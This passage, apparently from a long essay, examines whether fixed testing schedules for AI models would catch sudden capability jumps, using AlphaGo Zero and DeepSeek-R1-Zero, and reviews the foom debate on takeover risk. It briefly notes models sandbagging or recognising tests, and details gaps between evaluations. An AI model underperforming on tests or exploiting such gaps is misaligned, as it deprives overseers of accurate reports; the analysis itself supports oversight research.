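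The result depends on when the tests fall. With tests at 10 and 40 hours, the tester first sees a program that favors a weak corner move, then one that overtook AlphaGo Lee only four hours earlier. The tester could still stop the run with almost half of it left. With tests at 8 and 32 hours, the program is still slightly weaker than AlphaGo Lee at the second test. The run ends before the next test, due at 128 hours, so the tester can learn what happened only by testing the finished program.

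If tests come at every fourfold increase in compute, there is an even chance that one falls between hours 36 and 72, when AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee but still training. This assumes that every starting point is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Those 36 hours cover one doubling of compute, while a fourfold interval covers two. Testing at every doubling would always put a test in that window. Anthropic mentioned a twofold interval in 2023 as an option for more dangerous models. With the same first test at 1.1 hours, it would have required seven tests instead of four.

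The same exercise works for AlphaZero, again counting back from the end of each run.

| Run | Last test before overtaking | Opponent overtaken | First test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 18 hours | AlphaGo Lee, 36 hours | 72 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 2 hours 15 minutes | Stockfish, 4 hours | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 45 minutes | Elmo, under 2 hours | 3 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | 2 hours 8 minutes | AlphaGo Lee, 8 hours | 8 hours 30 minutes |
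| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | 19.5 hours | AlphaGo Lee, 30 hours | 78 hours |

The test comes half an hour after AlphaZero overtakes AlphaGo Lee in one Go run and two days after in the other. Both runs use the same testing rule and learning method, so the difference comes mostly from luck and the length of the run.

Once the buffer is included, Anthropic's original rule would, in theory, have worked on AlphaGo Zero. If the level of concern is AlphaGo Lee's strength, which AlphaGo Zero reached at hour 36, a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at hour 6. The test at 4.5 hours would come too early to set off the warning, but the test at 18 hours would set it off, 18 hours before the program overtook AlphaGo Lee. Even with the worst possible timing of tests, there would be 12 hours left.

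In practice, a tester would have had to set the warning threshold at the level the program reached after six hours, somewhere between the greedy beginner of hour 3 and the hour-10 player with its weak corner move. Nobody who hadn't seen the learning curve of a similar run would choose that level as the warning sign for a player stronger than the world champion. DeepMind had such a curve before the 40-day run, but not before the three-day run. A gap of 12 or 18 hours would also be far too short for a month-long round of testing, unless training stopped during the tests.

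### The same run on a fixed timetable

The four tests would have been more useful at equal intervals. If they had been run at 18, 36, 54 and 72 hours, the second would have come exactly when AlphaGo Zero reached AlphaGo Lee's level. If the rating rose steadily from there, it would have been about 380 points higher at each of the last two tests than at the one before. Daily tests would also have been useful. After one day AlphaGo Zero had overtaken a player trained on human games, and after two days, assuming the same steady rise, it would have been about 250 points above AlphaGo Lee.

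A rule that requires a test at each fourfold increase in compute puts most of its tests near the start, which makes sense if each increase brings roughly the same gain. Late in this run, the gains were larger than this spacing allowed for. The doubling from hour 36 to hour 72 alone added about 760 Elo points. By the trends researchers found in smaller games, a fourfold increase adds about 130 points in Connect Four and Pentago and about 310 in Hex. The same increase in compute can therefore mean that the new program beats the old one in two games out of three or in practically all of them.

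Testing at equal intervals helps only if the intervals are short enough for the length of the training run. Companies that test by the calendar set their intervals in months. AlphaGo Zero's whole run took about three days, so a company testing every three months would have tested it at most once during training.

This doesn't make the fourfold rule a bad one for language models. Anthropic wrote it for systems that learn many skills at once from text, in training runs that can last for months, and at a time when their abilities had mostly grown smoothly with compute. AlphaGo Zero learned a single skill from nothing, so it went from random moves to superhuman play within a few fourfold increases in compute. Applying the rule to AlphaGo Zero still shows that limiting compute between tests doesn't limit the change in ability unless someone already knows how the two are related.

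### A small training stage with a large effect

Later stages of training are a harder problem than AlphaGo Zero for a rule that schedules tests by compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in eight days of training, which used roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining its base model had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, according to DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, so the later stage added less than 4% to the compute. A rule that requires a test only when raw compute rises fourfold would not have required one in those eight days.

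Effective compute could solve this in principle, because it measures performance. Anthropic's 2025 policy defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the old model with K times as much compute. But Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, and called even that an open research question. It had no measure of the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so for those it used a six-month interval. Eight days fit into that interval about 22 times. Testing after the kind of training closest to AlphaGo Zero's therefore depended mainly on the slower trigger, the six-month interval, unless testers noticed the improvement in some other way.

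### Recent jumps from one model to the next

R1-Zero's improvement happened within one training run. Most published test results compare finished models, which may differ in size, data, training methods and the tools they can use. A jump in scores between two releases does not show how suddenly an ability appeared during training, or whether it took one run or several.

The clearest recent case is in hacking. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's new models High for cybersecurity risk, one step below Critical. Less than eight weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's next model, Astra, was the first to reach Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding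 each step.

Part of that change came from more evidence about the same model. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it concluded that Astra was at that level after running more tests.

All-or-nothing tests of hacking can also exaggerate a change. Taking over a computer network requires many steps in a row, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing them all. Small numbers of runs add uncertainty, since a model that fails ten runs out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. When each run is long and expensive, testers often cannot tell an impossible task from one the model would complete once in four or five tries.

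On a benchmark based on Connect Four, models went from unreliable in January 2026 to nearly saturated in April.

Broader measures change much more smoothly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. This score has risen fairly steadily, and more steeply for models trained to reason at length. The index can rise steadily even though single tests jump, because different tests jump at different times. In a plain average of 40 tests, one test that goes from 0 to 100% raises the average by only 2.5 points. Epoch AI's method is more elaborate, but an index of this kind will still barely reflect a leap in one dangerous skill if the model improves normally in the rest.

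The public record may also become less detailed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Months earlier, the company had described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a company trains several models between releases, outsiders will see all the progress at once, even if insiders saw it gradually.

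### Why Go was cheap to test

DeepMind could test AlphaGo Zero constantly, across roughly 700 checkpoints, because nobody had to judge the results. If a full test of a general-purpose model takes a month, 700 tests run one after another would take about 58 years.

Much of that month goes into work that requires people. Anthropic expected in 2023 that before a model with more dangerous capabilities was released, leading experts would spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get harmful help from it. Anthropic also considered controlled experiments in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

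An unfinished language model is also hard to test fairly. Every AlphaGo Zero checkpoint could play a complete game, but a language model partway through pretraining may not follow instructions well. Other training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests it could carry out. The 2023 policy therefore called for fine-tuning the checkpoints before testing them, which makes each test more expensive.

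A test result depends on how hard the testers try. Adding search to AlphaGo Zero's raw network raised its rating by more than 2,000 Elo points. DeepMind knew which search it would use in matches, but testers of a general model have to guess which tools and prompts a capable attacker might come up with months later. For this reason, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

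Finally, a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Go avoids this problem because a program can always play its own predecessor, so the test gets harder as the program improves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an example from early 2026 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached their ceiling, so the judgment rested primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

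By August, Axios reported, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. A survey can cover skills that no benchmark measures, but nobody can repeat it every six minutes. Staff who see a model improve a little each week also may not all mean the same thing by their answers.

### What quick tests on every checkpoint could catch

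Developers could test more often without repeating the whole month of work each time. The 2023 policy allowed testing in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and a more thorough one only if the model does well. A developer could run the simple test on every checkpoint and use the result to decide when to do the rest of the testing.

One very cheap measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

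perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. No one has to judge an answer, and any fresh text will do. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity together with other tests to judge when a model reaches a safety threshold, as ai-today.org reports in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

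Quick tests work well for detecting a broad change of pace. For example, a short math test on every checkpoint would have shown almost at once that R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers. On a 400-question test with scores near 50%, chance alone moves the difference between two checkpoints by about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point gain would stand out. Two-point gains would show up only as they accumulated over several checkpoints.

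Quick tests are much less informative about long tasks. A model that succeeds at a week-long project once in fifty tries will probably fail every attempt in a small sample, and its perplexity is a poor guide to whether it can finish one. Estimating a dangerous ability from a quick test's score requires knowing how the two are related. That takes results from similar models, as forecasts from small runs do in board games, and the relation may not hold when the training method changes. R1-Zero's training made it much better at competition math but left it a poor general assistant, so a quick test in either area would have given a misleading picture of the other.

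A quick test also cannot find a skill that nobody thought to include or a weakness that it never probes. KataGo would have passed any number of 400-game matches against its earlier versions without revealing that it could lose to a ring of stones. Unlike a Go program, a language model might also recognize that it is being tested and hold back. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among the abilities the company wants to study, and Anthropic's August report says that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

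Developers can partly make up for the gaps between tests by monitoring what a model does in the meantime. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. Monitoring can catch a model using a dangerous ability that no test covered, but only once the model has started to use it.

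## The argument from board games to general AI, premise by premise

The case for treating AlphaGo Zero as a warning about AI in general rests on four claims:

1. A simple learning method passed centuries of human skill within days.
2. The range of human ability is a narrow band, and AI crosses it quickly.
3. General AI systems will have a training loop comparable to self-play.
4. Large gains in general ability can therefore fall between one test and the next.

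AlphaGo Zero is direct evidence only for the first claim. Since 2017, people debating the program have mostly agreed on what happened in Go but disagreed about how much of it would happen again with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the mental work people do.

### Premise 1: a simple method and centuries of skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for one AI system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance much as economies do, through many small contributions from many companies. Yudkowsky expected a few deep improvements in design to matter far more.

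In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. He noted that people had developed Go openings and tactics over centuries and taught them to children, and that the program got stronger by discarding all of this knowledge. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a design simpler than its previous one. Yudkowsky's earlier case for foom had centered on programs that improve their own design, but the laboratory had advanced this quickly without one. He had lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed, and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

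The evidence supports most of this. AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, finished weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so centuries of human play gave no lasting advantage. DeepMind's comparison of network designs supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But DeepMind's lead was short. Yudkowsky thought other groups might lack the chips or the expertise to copy the program, but Facebook and then a single programmer with about 27 GPUs had superhuman programs within two years.

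One reader of the essay tried to estimate how much faster AlphaGo Zero had learned than humanity. If 120 million people have each played two games a day for sixty years, they have played about five trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played about five million, a millionth as many. Other readers objected that serious players learn mostly by solving problems and discussing games, so the number of games is a poor measure of human learning. Most of those trillions of games also taught people things that others already knew. It is safer to compare AlphaGo Zero with a single person, who could not play nearly as many games as it needed.

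Hanson replied that Go is too small a subject to settle whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. These tools together have not produced general intelligence, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another of them. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is most of the work.

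Hanson also compared companies with countries. One invention can transform a single product, but a country makes thousands of products, so single inventions barely affect its total output. He thought an AGI would resemble a country in this respect. He asked anyone who disagreed to collect data showing that some kinds of AI software advance in larger steps than other software does.

AlphaZero fits Hanson's description well, since DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, but language models fit it less well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made this point about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay. GPT-3 had a simple, standard design and used a lot of compute, and without further training it beat many specialized programs at their own tasks. A year later, he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead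 of everyone else.

One design that covers so many tasks is close to what Hanson had doubted. But GPT-3 learned from human writing, so it depended on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use. A lead of a year or two over other laboratories is also very different from outgrowing the rest of the world.

The first claim, as applied to Go, chess and shogi, is about as certain as any in this field. It is weak evidence about broad systems, because no broad system has yet reached a high level from scratch.

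### Premise 2: how wide the human range is

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* makes a bold version of the second claim, that AI "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do something as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. The essay's main example is Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is accurate for matches, although Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo.

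Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that the general statement has so far been false for chess, mathematics, essays, code and recognizing dogs in pictures. He wrote that it is true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals. Longer records support him. Grace found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that chess programs entered the human range by 1957 and passed the highest human rating in 2006.

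A defender of the essay conceded most of this. Go took about eight years, counting from 2009, and chess took about forty. He suggested the weaker claim that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually fall behind within a few years.

He also argued that the crossing looks much faster for a narrow task with a minimum standard. Suppose someone needs a program that recognizes dogs with less than 10% errors, and a careful person makes about 5%. The best network of 2012 made too many errors to do the job, but by 2014 or 2015 a machine could do it. That machine was immediately better than a person for most purposes, because it was faster and cheaper and never got tired.

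The time a program takes to cross the human range therefore depends on where one starts to measure. A program can spend decades at amateur level and then pass all the professionals in a few months. If a skill becomes dangerous only near expert level, the shorter period is the one that matters to testers.

AI has improved quickly at mathematics since Greenblatt wrote. It reached the silver-medal standard at the high-school Olympiad in July 2024. In November 2026 it contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. AI went from the level of very gifted teenagers to that result in 28 months. Tests run every July would have given only two measurements in between, in 2025 and 2026.

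### What a few years near human level would change

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, thought the difference between a sudden and a gradual crossing was too important to leave out. If AI stays near human level for several years in skills such as programming and research, the world will have dealt with weaker AI before far more capable AI arrives. Governments and companies would have had a clear warning, and researchers could study how near-human systems misbehave, test ways of controlling them, and use them for safety work. One commenter estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

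The length of the window matters just as much for testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a three-year window would include six to twelve reports. A crossing as fast as AlphaGo Zero's would start and finish between two consecutive reports.

Yudkowsky answered that a slow crossing does not remove the main danger. He compared AI to a dragon that grows up in a city. Whether it grows up in a day or in ten years, it eventually becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and what its owners learned from practicing with the baby then has to be right the first time.

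Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains when conditions change. But a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show that methods that worked before will fail. One has to say what is different about a system that could take over. Yudkowsky named several differences, including that the AI would be smarter than any individual human and would have options it never had in training.

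The Go record can't be used to choose between them, because a Go program cannot act outside the game. It is evidence only about how long the window might be, which depends on the skill and on how closely developers watch that skill.

### AlphaGo and the trend before it

If AlphaGo was a break from the past, steady progress in general AI today is less reassuring. In 2021, Yudkowsky debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve quickly but without sudden leaps.

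Christiano first argued that AlphaGo's jump was modest. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs had gained about one stone of strength a year, where a stone is the head start that offsets a one-rank difference between amateurs. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from faster hardware. That is roughly what the old trend would have given.

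The later versions were harder to explain this way. Christiano put the old rate at about 200 Elo points a year and the best AlphaGo Zero at about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

DeepMind made that gain in about five years, which puts the program 11 years ahead of schedule. More computing power during games accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gains at the highest levels of play. Christiano first guessed that AlphaGo Zero was five years ahead, but settled on about ten after doing the calculations.

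A ten-year jump in progress is large by the standard of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats jumps of more than about ten years as rare, and had confirmed only about five in any field. The ten-year figure, which came from the person arguing for smooth progress, is right at the edge of that category.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone looking back could always find a scale on which events had been predictable, and he thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano answered that the figures for the old trend came from a graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

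In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended that trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol one year after the predicted date. Yamashita may have been partly lucky, because progress slowed after his forecast, and the same method would probably have given a later date in early 2015.

The old trend was also a poor guide to progress after programs passed the champions. From AlphaGo Lee, in March 2016, to the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had finished by about April 2017, the rating rose by 1,446 points. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken seven years instead of thirteen months. Someone who knew only the trend could have anticipated when programs would pass the champions and still have badly underestimated how strong they would be a year later.

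Christiano attributed the jump mainly to money. Hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind, so a lot of easy progress remained. Important technologies usually attract investment while they are still bad, and by the time they matter, many companies are improving them in small steps. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors or airplanes. Yudkowsky thought a decisive invention was more likely, and pointed out that the first atomic bomb was not a small improvement on an existing product. Christiano accepted the example as about the most extreme on record, but noted that the bomb took years of work and a visible share of American military spending.

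If AlphaGo's jump came from outspending earlier Go projects, it is weak evidence for a similar jump in general AI, where several companies already spend many billions and no newcomer could outspend them all by the same factor. This reasoning would not apply to a new method that needed little money.

AI Impacts also considered AlphaZero separately, because some people saw its ability to learn several games with one method as a discontinuity. The group had not checked whether anyone had previously tried hard to make progress on that measure. Even if it was a discontinuity, one case among many areas of AI would barely raise the probability of another in any particular area.

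The evidence for the second premise is mixed. AI went quickly from expert to champion level in Go, and it has recently crossed a comparable gap in mathematics. But crossing the whole human range took decades of research in both board games. AI has crossed that range in hours only within a single training run, and such runs have needed special conditions.

### Premise 3: how much of the training loop carries over

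The table compares six of those conditions across four kinds of task. The third column covers systems such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof, and the last covers work such as running a company, treating patients or planning a series of experiments.

| | Go, chess and shogi | Dota 2 and StarCraft II | Checkable math and code | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Yes, and fast enough for look-ahead | The game itself, which runs more slowly | A proof checker or code interpreter | None, or a rough approximation |
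| Automatic score | The game result | The game result, plus hand-written rewards in Dota 2 | Correct answers, passed tests, checked proofs | Rare; people or other models judge |
| Opponent that keeps pace | The program itself | Current and older versions | Tasks the model sets itself, though these loops often stall | None built in |
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights, or human games | A model trained on human text | A model trained on human text |
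| Cost of experience | 4.9 million games in three days | About 45,000 years of play in ten months | About 5.3 million answers in eight days | Each attempt can take days to years |
| Breadth of skill | One game per network | One game per network | Many kinds of checkable problem | Very wide |

The properties in the first three rows explain why AlphaGo Zero could improve without help, and open-ended work lacks all three. Diplomacy is an intermediate case. It has exact rules and a clear score, but self-play alone could not teach an agent which conventions its human partners follow.

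A language model has far more breadth than any Go program, but it got most of that breadth from human text. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that this may be unavoidable, because people learn most of what they know from other people. Someone who has never been to China, for example, can only learn facts about it from what others have said or written. In Go, by contrast, everything there is to know follows from the board and the rules.

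The time needed to gain experience may be the hardest of these differences to remove. Adding chips does not shorten an attempt that has to wait for a customer, a court or a growing plant. Suppose a system needed as many attempts at a real task as AlphaGo Zero needed games, and could make 10,000 attempts at once. Training would take about eight hours if each attempt took a minute, 16 months if each took a day, and about 40 years if each took a month. These figures are only illustrative, because a system that learns more from each attempt would need fewer.

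Yudkowsky had expected this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn it with the whole game in front of them. AlphaGo Zero learned as much in three days. So when people learn something slowly, the reason may be that they are slow learners, not that the data arrives slowly. He asked anyone whose argument relied on data arriving slowly to state that assumption openly, because being wrong about it could be fatal, and to watch for evidence against it.

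This is a good reply to anyone who infers from human history that AI must take centuries too, but it doesn't show that data is plentiful in any particular field. For example, however quickly doctors think, they have to wait and see who has a heart attack to learn whether a drug prevents them.

In its essay, MIRI accepts this kind of bottleneck. A car that drives a hundred times faster doesn't get the shopping done a hundred times faster, because there is still traffic and time in the store. But MIRI expects a fast thinker to find ways around much of the delay. Designers of space probes can't test their work several times a day, as software developers can, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. A system that thinks thousands of times faster than people could prepare for every experiment that way. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulation of Go, but the time saved on other experiments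 would depend on how accurate the system's simulations were.

### Byrnes: a different algorithm, closer to AlphaZero

The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects someone to discover a different algorithm that learns more like the human brain does. He considers AlphaZero the better analogy for that algorithm.

He argues that language models become useful early because they copy what people have written, but that human knowledge then limits them. An algorithm that learns without copying has to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, so it looks useless for most of its development. Once it can reach human understanding, there is no obvious reason for its progress to stop there. He concludes that most of the work comes before anyone notices, and that very little more is needed to go from impressive to far beyond human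 ability.

Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. A training run might last a couple of weeks on as little as one gaming graphics card. He doesn't rule out that the first run to produce impressive results would also be the first to reach superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. This scenario doesn't require the AI to improve its own design.

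AlphaGo Zero's history partly matches the pattern, since DeepMind took much longer to find a stable form of self-play than the program then took to overtake AlphaGo Lee. But the rules of Go scored every game without error, and self-play gave the program an equally strong opponent throughout training. Byrnes's algorithm would need substitutes for both.

He answers that general intelligence consists of working things out, so a new system would not need to know everything in advance. In his example, a system that knew nothing about cryptocurrency could spend a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and end up ahead of the world's experts. The example suits his case because cryptocurrency exists in software and has an enormous written record. A day of reading would help much less with a question that requires experiments nobody has done.

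A common objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions are seldom overlooked for long, but names a few that were, including wheels on suitcases. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had stayed unsolved despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. The long time it took to solve still supports his point that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. AI's role in solving it fits less well with his prediction that language models will remain a convenience for researchers, like a search engine.

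AI Impacts had already considered the general form of this argument, under the heading "one algorithm". Society has discovered many simple and valuable things, but large jumps have been rare, so expecting one in AI requires a reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention. Byrnes offers the brain as that reason, because its one basic design fits in a small genome and has learned farming, physics and business without being redesigned for any of them.

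Byrnes also challenges those who expect a slow transition to name the bottleneck. The time needed to gain experience is a plausible candidate for tasks whose results take months to appear, but much less plausible for programming or mathematics. The brain shows that a general learner can exist, but it takes decades to train, and nobody has built the kind he describes. The self-play results make his scenario easier to imagine, but there is little direct evidence for it yet.

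### Silver and Sutton: learning from the world itself

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton developed much of the theory behind reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They argue that models have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science.

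TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarizes a division of recent AI history into three eras. AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, GPT-3 opened the era of human data, and the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof.

The agents they describe would differ from a chatbot in four ways. They would learn over one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act on and observe the world directly. Their rewards would come from what happens in the world, rather than from a person judging their actions in advance. Their planning would draw on that experience as well as on human ways of reasoning.

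This would solve part of the third premise's problem. An agent that runs a greenhouse, for example, could take its reward from the weight of the harvest, which would give it an automatic score without a simulator or a person to grade its decisions. But it would still have to wait for the crop to grow before it got that score. AlphaProof, the new era's first example, had no such wait, because a proof checker is as fast and exact as the rules of Go.

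Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this idea. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round. Three of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that in June the company chose Google's cloud service to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners".

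Sutton has started a laboratory too, with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

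If they are right, AlphaGo Zero's exact simulator was its least typical feature. An agent that learns from the world would improve only as fast as real events give it experience, except where it can run many copies of itself to collect experience at once. Investors' funding shows that they take this approach seriously, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

The third premise is therefore well supported where a program can check results quickly, as in mathematics and much of programming. For other work, it is a forecast that no training run has yet confirmed, although experienced people believe it strongly enough to build companies on it.

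### Premise 4: gains between tests if only checkable skills grow this fast

If the third premise holds only for checkable tasks, the fourth claim still holds for those tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its gains in competition mathematics in eight days. AlphaGo Zero could have gone from mediocre to unbeatable between two tests under Anthropic's original rule of testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute.

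This conclusion is narrower than the original argument's, but it still covers some dangerous abilities. Breaking into computers is one of them, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A developer could train for it much as for competition programming, and the skill could grow a lot in a few days. Attempts to manipulate voters or grow a pathogen are much harder to score, and their real outcomes take far longer to appear. These abilities would probably grow more slowly, or arrive as side effects of other training. A sensible schedule would most often test the skills that a program can check.

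Programming and mathematics also matter because AI researchers use both in their daily work. Rapid gains there might speed up AI research, and faster research might then bring gains everywhere else. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists this kind of recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms and better coordination between AI agents.

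Some parts of AI research are easy to check. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, or whether a small network learns better after a change. Silver has described a DeepMind system that found its own reinforcement-learning algorithm by trial and error, and says the algorithm outperformed all those designed by people. Other parts are slow or hard to score. A large training run takes weeks or months, and it may be unclear for years whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

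Simple arithmetic shows why the slow parts matter. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of the work that speeds up | That work is 10 times faster | That work is 100 times faster | That work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

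If half of the work stays slow, even instant programming only doubles the pace. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, six months of research produces about as much as 32 months did before, and tests every six months are much too far apart. The formula assumes that the slow work stays the same. If programming were fast, researchers might change their methods to need fewer large runs, which would increase the speedup.

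A feedback loop adds a second effect, because each improvement may make the next one quicker. Suppose AI first takes 12 months to double in some measure of research ability, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.9, the first four doublings finish after about 12, 23, 33 and 41 months, and tests every six months would show each one separately. If r is 0.5, they finish after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months, and in theory infinitely many fit in before month 24. Some physical limit would end the process, but the test at month 18 would give little idea of the result at month 24. If r is above 1, because good ideas get harder to find, progress slows down.

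Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. AI Impacts would take a fast loop more seriously if quantitative models of the relationships involved predicted one. Byrnes thinks the question matters less than people suppose, because in his scenario an AI that can do excellent research has already learned to do nearly everything else.

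Christiano came close to agreeing with Yudkowsky on one point. He accepted that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at chess, progress would be extremely fast, but he doubted that this would begin suddenly. Developers can measure how well AI systems do AI research without human help, and he expected that ability to rise gradually from a low level, so developers would see AI improving AI while the effect was still weak. Yudkowsky expected a threshold, comparable to the one between earlier primates and humans, below which the measurements would look unimpressive.

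The board game results don't settle this, because AlphaZero improved its play but not its training method. Measurements of how well AI systems do AI research would be better evidence, but they are still so limited that Anthropic has had to rely heavily on a survey of its staff.
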